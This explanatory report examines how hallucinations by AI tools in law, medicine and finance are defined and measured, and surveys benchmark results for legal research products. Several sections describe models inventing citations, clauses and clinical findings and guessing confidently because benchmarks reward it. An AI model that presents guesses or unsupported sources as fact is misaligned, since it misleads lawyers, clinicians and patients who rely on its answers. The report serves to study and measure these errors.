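# Hallucinated content in legal, medical and financial advice: how error rates are measured and what must be checked and disclosed

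## What counts as a hallucination in legal, medical or financial advice?

A hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it cites. The word came into general use with chatbots such as ChatGPT. These chatbots are built on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Lawyers, doctors and financial analysts now use such models for research, note-taking and summaries, and invented content has appeared in court filings, patient records and company reports.

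Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The province of Ontario used simulated recordings to test "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). In a Microsoft demonstration in February 2023, the Bing chatbot summarised the earnings report of the clothing company Gap and gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9%, which the researcher Dmitri Brereton found to be wrong, as Fortune (2023) reported.

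A usable definition has to deal with all three of these errors, which differ in kind. The lawyer's cases did not exist, Gap's margin contradicted a public document, and the finding about masses might have been true of a real patient.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of development, engineers tune these probabilities to match a very large collection of text. No step in this process looks up a fact. If the training text repeats a fact often, as it does with the capitals of countries, the right word gets a high probability. If the fact appears only once or not at all, the model can still predict the form of an answer, so it produces a plausible-looking date or case name.

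Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (three of whom worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining makes some of this error unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof uses the model to sort true statements from an equal number of random plausible falsehoods, accepting any statement to which the model gives a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model generates falsehoods is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus two corrections that are usually small. One correction is the ratio of valid to false answers, which is 1 to 364 for a birthday. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, a gap that pretraining itself reduces.

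Nobody can tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones if they have never seen them, so a model trained this way must get some wrong. The minimum error rate follows from an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

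The argument fits legal citations less well than birthdays. Other texts mention a published work many times, and presumably a reported case too, so the rule about one-off facts predicts few errors. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. This explanation is more conjectural than the theorem, but it points to the remedy that legal publishers chose, attaching a database.

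### What retrieval adds, and where it fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches documents and then uses them to write its answer. Magesh and colleagues liken it to an open-book exam. If asked what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a plain model can draw only on what it learned in training. A RAG system searches a legal database for the case and adds what it finds to the model's input alongside the question, and the model then answers using both.

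The model still writes its answer by predicting the next word, and the answer can be no better than the search results it is based on. Legal search is hard because judges build doctrine across many opinions, so the answer may not be in any single document. Search software also mostly ranks documents by similarity of wording, and a passage with all the right words may come from the wrong state or decade. Even when the search finds an exception to a general rule, the model may follow the general rule, which appeared far more often in its training data.

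Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. No such judge ever served. The tool returned a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had written the opinion, and the tool's description implied that a third judge had written it.

Supplying the document directly does not prevent wrong answers either. Fortune (2023) reported a test in which researchers loaded the complete documents needed for 150 questions about company filings into the chat window. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, answered 118 correctly and left only 4% unanswered, but it gave 26 wrong answers, more than it had given without the full documents. The model is long out of date, but the trade-off still matters because a system that answers more often has more chances to be wrong.

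### Correct, grounded, or neither

A RAG system shows its sources, so either its statements or its citations can be wrong, and Magesh and colleagues code the two separately. They code an answer as correct if it is true and relevant, incorrect if it contains any factual inaccuracy, and a refusal if the system declines to answer or gives an irrelevant reply. They then code each correct answer as grounded if it cites relevant legal authority for its key propositions, ungrounded if it cites nothing for them, and misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support them or does not apply. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded.

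Their worked example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that it does.

| Answer | Coding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Constitution protects the right, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
| The Constitution protects the right, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case on police questioning | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucination |
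| The Constitution protects the right, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| There is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| The system declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

Definitions differ on whether the *Miranda* answer is a hallucination, since its legal conclusion is right. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes of a lecture by Kalai, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs, and one could argue either way under that definition. Magesh and colleagues count the answer as a hallucination because it falsely asserts that a source supports the claim. They do not count the answer without a citation, which is less useful but asserts nothing false.

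Companies that sell legal research tools have used narrower definitions. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, appeared to limit the word to invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to plausible but completely false responses. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query would be hallucination-free by that standard. By their own definition, the tools they tested from the two companies hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

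The narrow definition's one practical merit is that it is easier to apply. A quick lookup settles whether a case exists, but deciding whether it supports a proposition takes a trained reader, and trained readers sometimes disagree. That is a reason to count fabricated citations separately, but hardly a reason to ignore real cases that don't support the propositions they are cited for.

### Faithful to the document, or true of the world

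Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for generated text that departed from a supplied document, such as an article the model had to summarise. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the meaning widened to anything false about the world as models became more capable. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) formalises the two meanings as tests. The faithfulness test flags any claim that the reference does not support, while the factual test flags only claims that contradict the reference or are untrue. A true statement that does not appear in the reference and is not supported by it therefore fails the faithfulness test but passes the factual test.

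The Ontario note shows why medicine needs the faithfulness test. A clinical note records what happened in the room, so "no masses found" is an invention even if the patient has no masses. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking hospital discharge summaries, uses the same test, partly because software can compare each statement with the patient's electronic record.

Records can be wrong, though. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported on a healthy London man in his twenties who had attended hospital with tonsillitis. An AI-generated summary in his file wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and likely angina, and he then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. The invitation was presumably faithful to the record. Legal research has a similar problem, so Magesh and colleagues depart from computer-science usage and classify an answer as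 misgrounded if it accurately reports a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction.

### Omissions, stale facts and bad advice

Omissions, which are relevant facts left out of an answer or summary, should be counted separately. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario reported that nine of the 20 approved scribes produced notes with fabricated content, and that 17 missed details about the patient's mental health in at least one of two tests. It used a separate category, "incorrect information", for the 12 scribes that recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Under the wider definition, those notes would also count as hallucinations, because they state a wrong drug name as fact.

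Outdated information is harder to classify. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned but that described the old standard. A statement that was once true is a hallucination if the system presents it as current, but accurate if the system says when it applied. Answer keys also go out of date. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the claim that 19 EU member states use the euro as an example of a factual hallucination, and lists 20 as the correct number. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so the correct number is now 21.

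Poor judgement does not count as hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses "hallucination" only for unsupported real-world facts and treats any other incorrect output as an error. A chatbot that accurately describes a volatile share fund and recommends it to someone who needs the money next month has given bad advice without hallucinating. The difference can depend on how the output is presented. Some of the Ontario notes included blood tests and referrals for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Recording such a blood test as part of the agreed plan is fabrication, whereas suggesting it to the doctor would be a matter of judgement.

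### Why models guess

Pretraining explains where false statements come from. Developers then train their models further, partly to get rid of these statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how the field scores them. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer or admitting that the answer is not known, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

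Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and an abstention scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than 0 whenever *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

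Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and left 63.2% unanswered. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each error loses a point, however, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. A deduction of a tenth of a point per error is enough to reverse the ranking.

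In February 2026, they also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model produced two answers, compared them and abstained if they disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 49% to 42%, while its average score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who cares about an accuracy leaderboard would therefore leave the safeguard out. This is good evidence about what such leaderboards reward. They plausibly steer developers' decisions too, but the experiment did not test that.

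Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing. A model that is unsure can also hedge its answer rather than abstain or guess with confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes to redefine hallucination as confident error, so that a wrong answer with an honest expression of doubt would not count. That suits professional advice, where hedging is common. But a system that hedged every answer would be of little use, even though it would never be counted as hallucinating. The proposal guards against this by requiring each hedge to match the model's own uncertainty about that answer.

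### Publishers, and the price of a confident error

An examiner sets the penalty for a wrong answer on a test, but in law, medicine and finance the penalty depends on the consequences, and part of it may fall on the publisher. A publisher here is anyone who puts content before readers under their own name, including legal, medical and news publishers, firms that issue reports, and companies whose chatbots answer the public. Sherwood News reported such problems at the consultancies EY and Deloitte, and Deloitte offered the Australian government a partial refund. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* observes that a policy made up by a company's chatbot carries the same authority to a customer as a real one.

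A reader who gets no answer usually loses only the time it takes to look elsewhere, while a reader who gets a confident error has no reason to look. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a fluent, plausible note gets past a busy clinician who glances at it before signing off. Even noticing the error may not be enough. In the London case, a health service representative told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the mistake, got distracted and saved the uncorrected version.

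Magesh and colleagues consider misgrounded citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases because, to find the fault, someone has to open the source, read it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim. A lawyer who would give up ten good answers to avoid filing a single false one has in effect set *c* at 10, and should want a tool that abstains whenever its confidence is below about 91%.

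## How is a hallucination rate calculated, and why do the figures differ so much?

A buyer who wants a tool that abstains when unsure needs to know how often each tool is wrong, but published rates differ enormously. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a hallucination rate of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On the medical questions in HALLUHARD's own test, GPT-5's rate was 92.8%. Both tests split answers into single claims and check each one.

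Researchers calculate a hallucination rate in six steps. They choose a set of questions, collect the system's answers, and split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. They then look for evidence on each claim, judge whether the evidence supports it, and divide the number of failures by some total.

Every step of the calculation involves a choice that affects the result. Suppose an answer states that a company must report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. An evaluator could count two claims, or three by treating the deadline as a separate claim. If only the deadline is wrong, the rate for this answer is 50% with two claims and 33% with three.

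### One system, four rates

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares eight RAG systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. It uses 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code. The ordinary hallucination rates include all claims that the evidence does not support, while the "strict" rates include only claims that the evidence contradicts. The table gives the results on the GDPR questions for GPT-5 combined with BM25, a search method that ranks documents by matching keywords.

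| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict claim-level | Contradicted claims ÷ all claims | 0.9% |
| Claim-level | Unsupported or contradicted claims ÷ all claims | 1.5% |
| Strict answer-level | Answers with at least one contradicted claim ÷ all answers | 10.7% |
| Answer-level | Answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ÷ all answers | 20.1% |

Based on the same 149 answers, a company could advertise the system as 99% accurate and a critic could object that one answer in five contains a hallucination.

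Most of the gap comes from the length of the answers, which averaged 17.9 claims each. If each claim independently had a 1.5% chance of being wrong, an answer of that length would have about a 24% chance (1 − 0.985^17.9) of containing at least one error.

The observed 20.1% is lower because errors cluster in the same answers. Das and colleagues counted 119 answers with no hallucinated claim, 15 with one, 11 with two, three with three and one with five. That makes 51 errors in 30 answers, and 36 of those errors were in just 15 answers. If each error had been in a different answer, 34% of the answers would have contained one. Errors would be expected to cluster if a single bad search result or misread provision can spoil several claims.

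The errors are more clustered than the comparison with 24% suggests. At 17.9 claims each, 149 answers contain about 2,670 claims, so 51 errors is a rate of 1.9%. The published 1.5% is probably an average of each answer's own rate, which gives a claim in a short answer more weight than a claim in a long one. At 1.9%, independent errors would affect about 29% of answers. Answers also vary a lot in length, and a very long one can contain many errors while counting only once, but by a rough calculation this lowers the prediction by only two percentage points.

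Answer length also makes it risky to compare systems on one rate alone. Mixtral, an open model, combined with a search method called E5, made only 6.0 claims per answer on the GDPR questions. Its claim-level rate was 4.7%, three times that of BM25 with GPT-5, but its answer-level rate was nearly the same at 21.5%. The two systems are about equally risky for someone who relies on the whole answer, but someone who checks every claim would find fewer errors per claim with GPT-5 and have three times as many claims to check.

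The choice between ordinary and strict rates can reverse a ranking. GPT-5 with E5 had the second-highest answer-level rate on the GDPR questions (36.2%) but the lowest strict rate (5.3%). Das and colleagues infer that most of its hallucinated claims were unsupported but not contradicted. This difference matters in law because an unsupported claim may still be true.

The strict figures need some caution, however, because some are higher than they should be. Contradicted claims should be a subset of the claims that fail the ordinary test, so a strict rate should never exceed the ordinary one. On the French questions, it does for four of the eight systems. BM25 with GPT-5, for example, has an ordinary answer-level rate of 8.3% and a strict rate of 16.6%. The two rates presumably come from separate rounds of labelling. If so, the difference between them is not a reliable measure of how many claims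 were unsupported but not contradicted.

### The choice of denominator

Das and colleagues divide by all the claims or all the answers. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, use a denominator that covers only part of the output. They gave four language models 510 commercial contracts and asked each model to extract 41 types of clause, such as a cap on liability, or to report that the contract had no such clause. Experts had already marked the clauses in each contract. For each clause that a model correctly found, an AI judge compared the model's text with the experts' version.

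A model can fail here by getting the content of a real clause wrong or by reporting a clause that does not exist. One possible rate divides the number of real clauses with wrong content by the number of real clauses found. Another adds the invented clauses to both the numerator and the denominator. The table also gives the share of all real clauses that each model found and reproduced correctly.

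| Model | Wrong content, among real clauses found | Wrong or invented, among all clauses reported | Real clauses found and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 65.5% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 62.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 63.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 63.7% | 35.7% |

Of the four models, Gemini 3 Flash did best at finding real clauses and worst at avoiding invented ones. It reported clauses readily, so it missed only 4.5% of the real ones but invented many others. The published rates imply about 42 invented clauses for every 100 real ones it found, compared with about 20 for Llama 3.3 70B, which missed 18% of the real clauses. A lawyer who will check every reported clause against the contract might well prefer Gemini, because that check makes invented clauses easy to reject, while missing ones are easy to overlook.

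The exact order of the models in the content column is uncertain because they differ by only a few points and nobody checked the AI judge's labels against human ones. The count of invented clauses is more reliable because it depends on the experts' annotations, not on the judge. The judge also failed any extract that dropped a condition or an exception, so some of the failures are omissions rather than hallucinations.

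Error rates also vary by type of clause, which an overall average does not show. Yadav and Gurugubelli found wrong content in 65% to 74% of the clauses about amounts and obligations, but in only 29% to 35% of those about dates. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had nearly identical averages but made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.2's errors more often involved adding a condition that was not in the contract, while Qwen3-32B's more often involved leaving one out.

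Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a firm that compares AI models, leaves correct answers out of the denominator altogether. Its formula is

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. The current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The result therefore reflects what a model can recall without looking anything up, and whether it declines to answer when it cannot. A legal or medical product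 that searches a database could do much better or, if the search goes wrong, worse.

The rate is easy to misread because its denominator includes only the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that is right on 70 of 100 questions and answers 59% of the rest wrongly gives about 18 wrong answers. One that is right on 50 and answers 11% of the rest wrongly gives five or six. The second model is safer in this case, but a lower rate does not guarantee fewer errors. If the model with the 59% rate were right on 90 questions, it would give about six wrong answers, while a model with the 11% rate that was right on only 20 would give about nine. The rate can also rise when a model gives more correct answers. Suppose a model has 18 wrong answers among 30 questions it did not get right, a rate of 60%. If it now correctly answers a question it had previously declined, its rate rises to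 62%, even though it still has 18 wrong answers.

The results from autumn 2026 show how much a model's hallucination rate can differ from the share of all questions it answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current version, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. That is about 57% of the questions it did not get right, so the model with the best net score has a high hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy.

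Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B was next at 8%. It appears from its name to be a very small model, which presumably answers few questions correctly and often declines to answer. Readers of this leaderboard also need each model's accuracy, because the number of wrong answers per hundred questions is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of those questions the model did not answer correctly.

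Kalai and colleagues objected that most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, but this one does. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 15% of its overall ranking of models on it, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations.

### HalluHard: long answers with citations

Short questions with a single right answer are easy to mark, but professionals mostly ask for explanations and then follow up. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test that kind of use. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They took 200 of the legal questions from the set that Magesh and colleagues used to test legal research tools. A language model wrote the other 50, modelled on past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.

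Each conversation has three turns. The model under test answers the opening question, and another language model then plays the user, reading the conversation so far and asking a natural follow-up question in each of the two remaining turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source in the text for each factual claim.

Software then extracts the cited claims from the answers in law, medicine and research, so claims without a citation are not counted. An AI judge checks each extracted claim by running up to five rounds of web search, opening the most promising pages and PDF files, and selecting the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. An earlier method, SAFE, read only short search-engine snippets, so it could reject a true claim if the supporting sentence was further down the page.

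The judge checks whether the source exists exactly as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number the judge could extract and verify. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of these three fields and at most five claims from each answer, or up to 1,500 claims per model and field.

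HalluHard's rules are severe. A claim fails if the citation gives the wrong page number, or if the source supports most of the claim but not all of it. A practising lawyer would consider some of these failures sloppy citation rather than hallucination. The rules are lenient when a website blocks access, because the judge then records no hallucination.

To test the judge, two postgraduates independently labelled about 120 claims from ten answers on research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while SAFE matched it on 94.0% and 81.8%. In law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. That reviewer could see each verdict beforehand, which tends to raise agreement. There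 was no equivalent check for the medical claims.

The table gives the results in law and medicine for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% |

Without search, a model has to cite medical guidelines from memory, and most of its claims fail. Search cut the medical hallucination rate by a third for GPT-5.2 and by two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. In law, search helped Claude but made no clear difference to GPT-5.2, whose rates with and without it were only two percentage points apart. GPT-5.2's legal rate varied more with how long it reasoned before answering, at 28.8% for low effort, 33.5% for medium and 25.7% for high.

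Once the models could search, invented sources accounted for a minority of their errors on the research questions. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues report that search reduced reference failures on these questions from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the overall hallucination rates with search were 52.6% and 29.6%, so about 46% of GPT-5.2's claims and 23% of Claude's cited a paper that exists but does not fully support them. One reason is that the models often could not open the PDF of a paper they had found. A check that only confirms that a source exists would have missed most of these errors. The proportions may differ in law and medicine, where the texts are easier to open, but HalluHard gives no such breakdown for those fields.

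The hallucination rate rose over the three turns in law, medicine and research. The models' earlier answers are part of their input, so they can repeat the mistakes in them. For the research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn, depending on the model, reappeared in a later turn. A test that asks only one question would therefore understate the rate in a long conversation.

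The newest model tested in HalluHard came out in December 2025, and newer models have since replaced all those tested. The rates probably overstate how often current models fail on the same questions, because the more capable models in each family that Fan and colleagues tested hallucinated less. For example, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% in law without reasoning, compared with 52.8% for GPT-5. The difference between inventing a source and misreporting a real one should stay relevant longer than the percentages.

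### When the judge is wrong

The postgraduates took around ten hours to label those 120 claims, which explains the appeal of an AI judge. But the judge's mistakes distort the measured rate, especially when the true rate is low.

Two numbers describe a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. Then

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

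Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated, a true rate of 5%, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of the 50 hallucinations, but also 95 of the 950 sound claims. The reported rate is 14%, nearly three times the true one, and about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. If half the claims were hallucinated, the reported rate would be exactly 50%, because the judge's misses and false alarms would cancel out.

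Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct surveys that rely on an imperfect diagnostic test.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A reported rate of 14% would mean a true rate of 7.3% if the specificity were 92%, but 2.6% if it were 88%. Testing the judge on a hundred claims is not enough to distinguish these cases. The judge may also be more accurate on some kinds of claim than others, so estimates from research papers may not hold for court opinions.

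Many studies publish only an agreement rate, which combines the two kinds of mistake. Fan and colleagues report both kinds. Their judge rejected a correct citation of a 2003 appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page number online. It also accepted a claim about when a pun can serve as a trademark, although the human reviewer found that the cited opinion set out no such rule. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity in law were both 86%, matching its agreement on content, a reported rate of 33% would correspond to a true rate of about 26%, a noticeable difference but probably too small to change a reader's assessment of the model.

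The figures from Das and colleagues are more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. The reported claim-level rate of 1.5% means the judge raised few false alarms, since wrongly flagging even 2% of sound claims would have produced a rate of at least 2%. But the judge could have missed many hallucinations. If it raised no false alarms but caught only half the hallucinations, the true rate would be 3%.

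Answer-level rates magnify false alarms, because one wrongly flagged claim is enough to count the whole answer as hallucinated. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of sound claims would flag about 17% of flawless answers that contained 17.9 claims each. Errors at that rate could account for most of the 20.1% in the worked example, so an answer-level rate for long answers means little unless people have checked a good sample of the flagged claims.

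### Which questions the test asks

Even a perfect judge measures the rate only for the questions that the researchers chose, and they have good reason to choose hard ones, because a test that every model passes cannot rank models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the firm removed the questions that had become too easy, and it warns that most models now score lower for that reason alone. Vectara, which ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents, likewise introduced a larger and "significantly more challenging" set of documents. In HalluHard, half the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. By contrast, LongFact asks about subjects that the web covers thoroughly, and GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on it.

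Some tests include false-premise questions, which assume something untrue. One example from Das and colleagues asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when the GDPR contains no such requirement. A good answer has to reject the assumption, but many systems answered as if it were true. Such questions made up only 4% of the main set, too few to support firm conclusions, so Das and colleagues also used 142 questions that a legal expert had written independently. Of the 71 on the GDPR, 26 had a false premise. BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 30.8% of its answers to these, compared with 15.6% for general research questions. On the GDPR, all six systems in this second test hallucinated most often on false-premise questions, but only two did on the French civil code.

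The mix of questions therefore affects the overall hallucination rate. With those two rates, the same system would hallucinate on about 21% of questions in a test where 37% had a false premise and the rest were general, but on about 16% in a test where 4% had a false premise. Questions with a false premise are not always the hardest. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to abstain when asked about artworks and papers that did not exist, but guessed when asked about real ones that were obscure. They suggest that models guess in these cases because even obscure items leave some trace in the training text.

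Hallucination rates can differ even between two sets of questions about the same law. On the French civil code, the answer-level rate of BM25 with GPT-5 was 8.3% on the main set and 33.8% on the expert's questions. On the GDPR, the answer-level rate rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%, but the claim-level rate rose from 1.5% to 7.2% because the answers were shorter, averaging 5.2 claims instead of 17.9. Das and colleagues conclude that their findings generalise, since the GPT-based systems still beat those built on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The broad ranking does hold across both sets, but the percentages clearly depend on the questions asked.

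The rate also depends on who is asking. Das and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 retrieval hallucinated in 26.2% of answers to civil-code questions typical of a legal expert and in 80.0% of answers to those typical of an ordinary citizen. They suggest that experts ask more precise questions, which leave less room for unsupported inferences. Precision cannot be the whole explanation, because on the GDPR the same system hallucinated less often on citizens' questions (20.0%) than on experts' (30.8%). Still, a rate measured on lawyers' questions is a poor guide to how often a chatbot will hallucinate when it answers the public.

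None of these tests estimates how often a tool hallucinates in ordinary use, which would require a random sample of the questions its users ask. Court records cannot provide that estimate either, because they contain only the errors that somebody caught. A law firm or hospital could randomly sample questions from its own logs and pay people to check the answers, but it would need a large sample to show that the rate is very low.

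## How often do AI tools get the law wrong?

Only the companies that run legal AI tools know what lawyers ask them, so published tests use questions that researchers or law firms wrote. The results range from wrong answers on most questions to a single invented citation among thousands. They depend partly on the age of the model, whether it could search a legal database, which country's law the questions covered, and whether the researchers checked what a source supports or only that it exists.

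### General chatbots in 2024

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first systematic measurement. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of US federal court, spread across years and regions. They put more than 800,000 queries about these cases to four general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

The queries covered 14 tasks. The easiest were to determine whether a case existed, which court decided it or who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones were to provide a quotation or determine whether the court had affirmed the lower court's decision. The hardest were to state a case's holding (the legal rule it establishes) or determine whether two cases agreed.

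For nine of the tasks, existing databases supplied the right answers. The other five had no answer key, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its wording, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the method misses wrong answers that agree with each other, so it gives only a minimum rate, and the true rate may have been much higher. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later compared 300 of the models' statements of holdings with the Westlaw database and confirmed only 42 as free of hallucination, although those 300 may not be typical.

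On the tasks with an answer key, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Magesh and colleagues, who include everyone who worked on the earlier study, give the range as 58% to 82%, and later papers cite both ranges. When asked whether two Supreme Court cases agreed, the models were wrong about half the time, no better than random guessing. They did best at confirming that a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes whether or not the case was real.

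These rates probably overstate how often the same models would have misled a practising lawyer. A random sample spread across the years includes many old and obscure cases, and the models did better on recent and prominent ones. All four models are also long out of date.

### Research tools with a legal database

Magesh and colleagues tested products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold to lawyers as a remedy for this problem. On March 22, 2024, before running the test, they publicly registered their questions, so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only the ones that made the tools fail. There were 202 questions:

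- 80 on general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam
- 70 on law that varies between jurisdictions or had recently changed
- 22 with a false premise
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers pasted each question into each product by hand. People with legal expertise then graded every answer as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, using the definitions given earlier. To test the grading, another person independently regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

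| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, appears as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often gave no usable answer. It searches articles by the company's in-house lawyers rather than cases and statutes. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. All three products hallucinated on fewer queries than GPT-4 did without a database, but among complete answers, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

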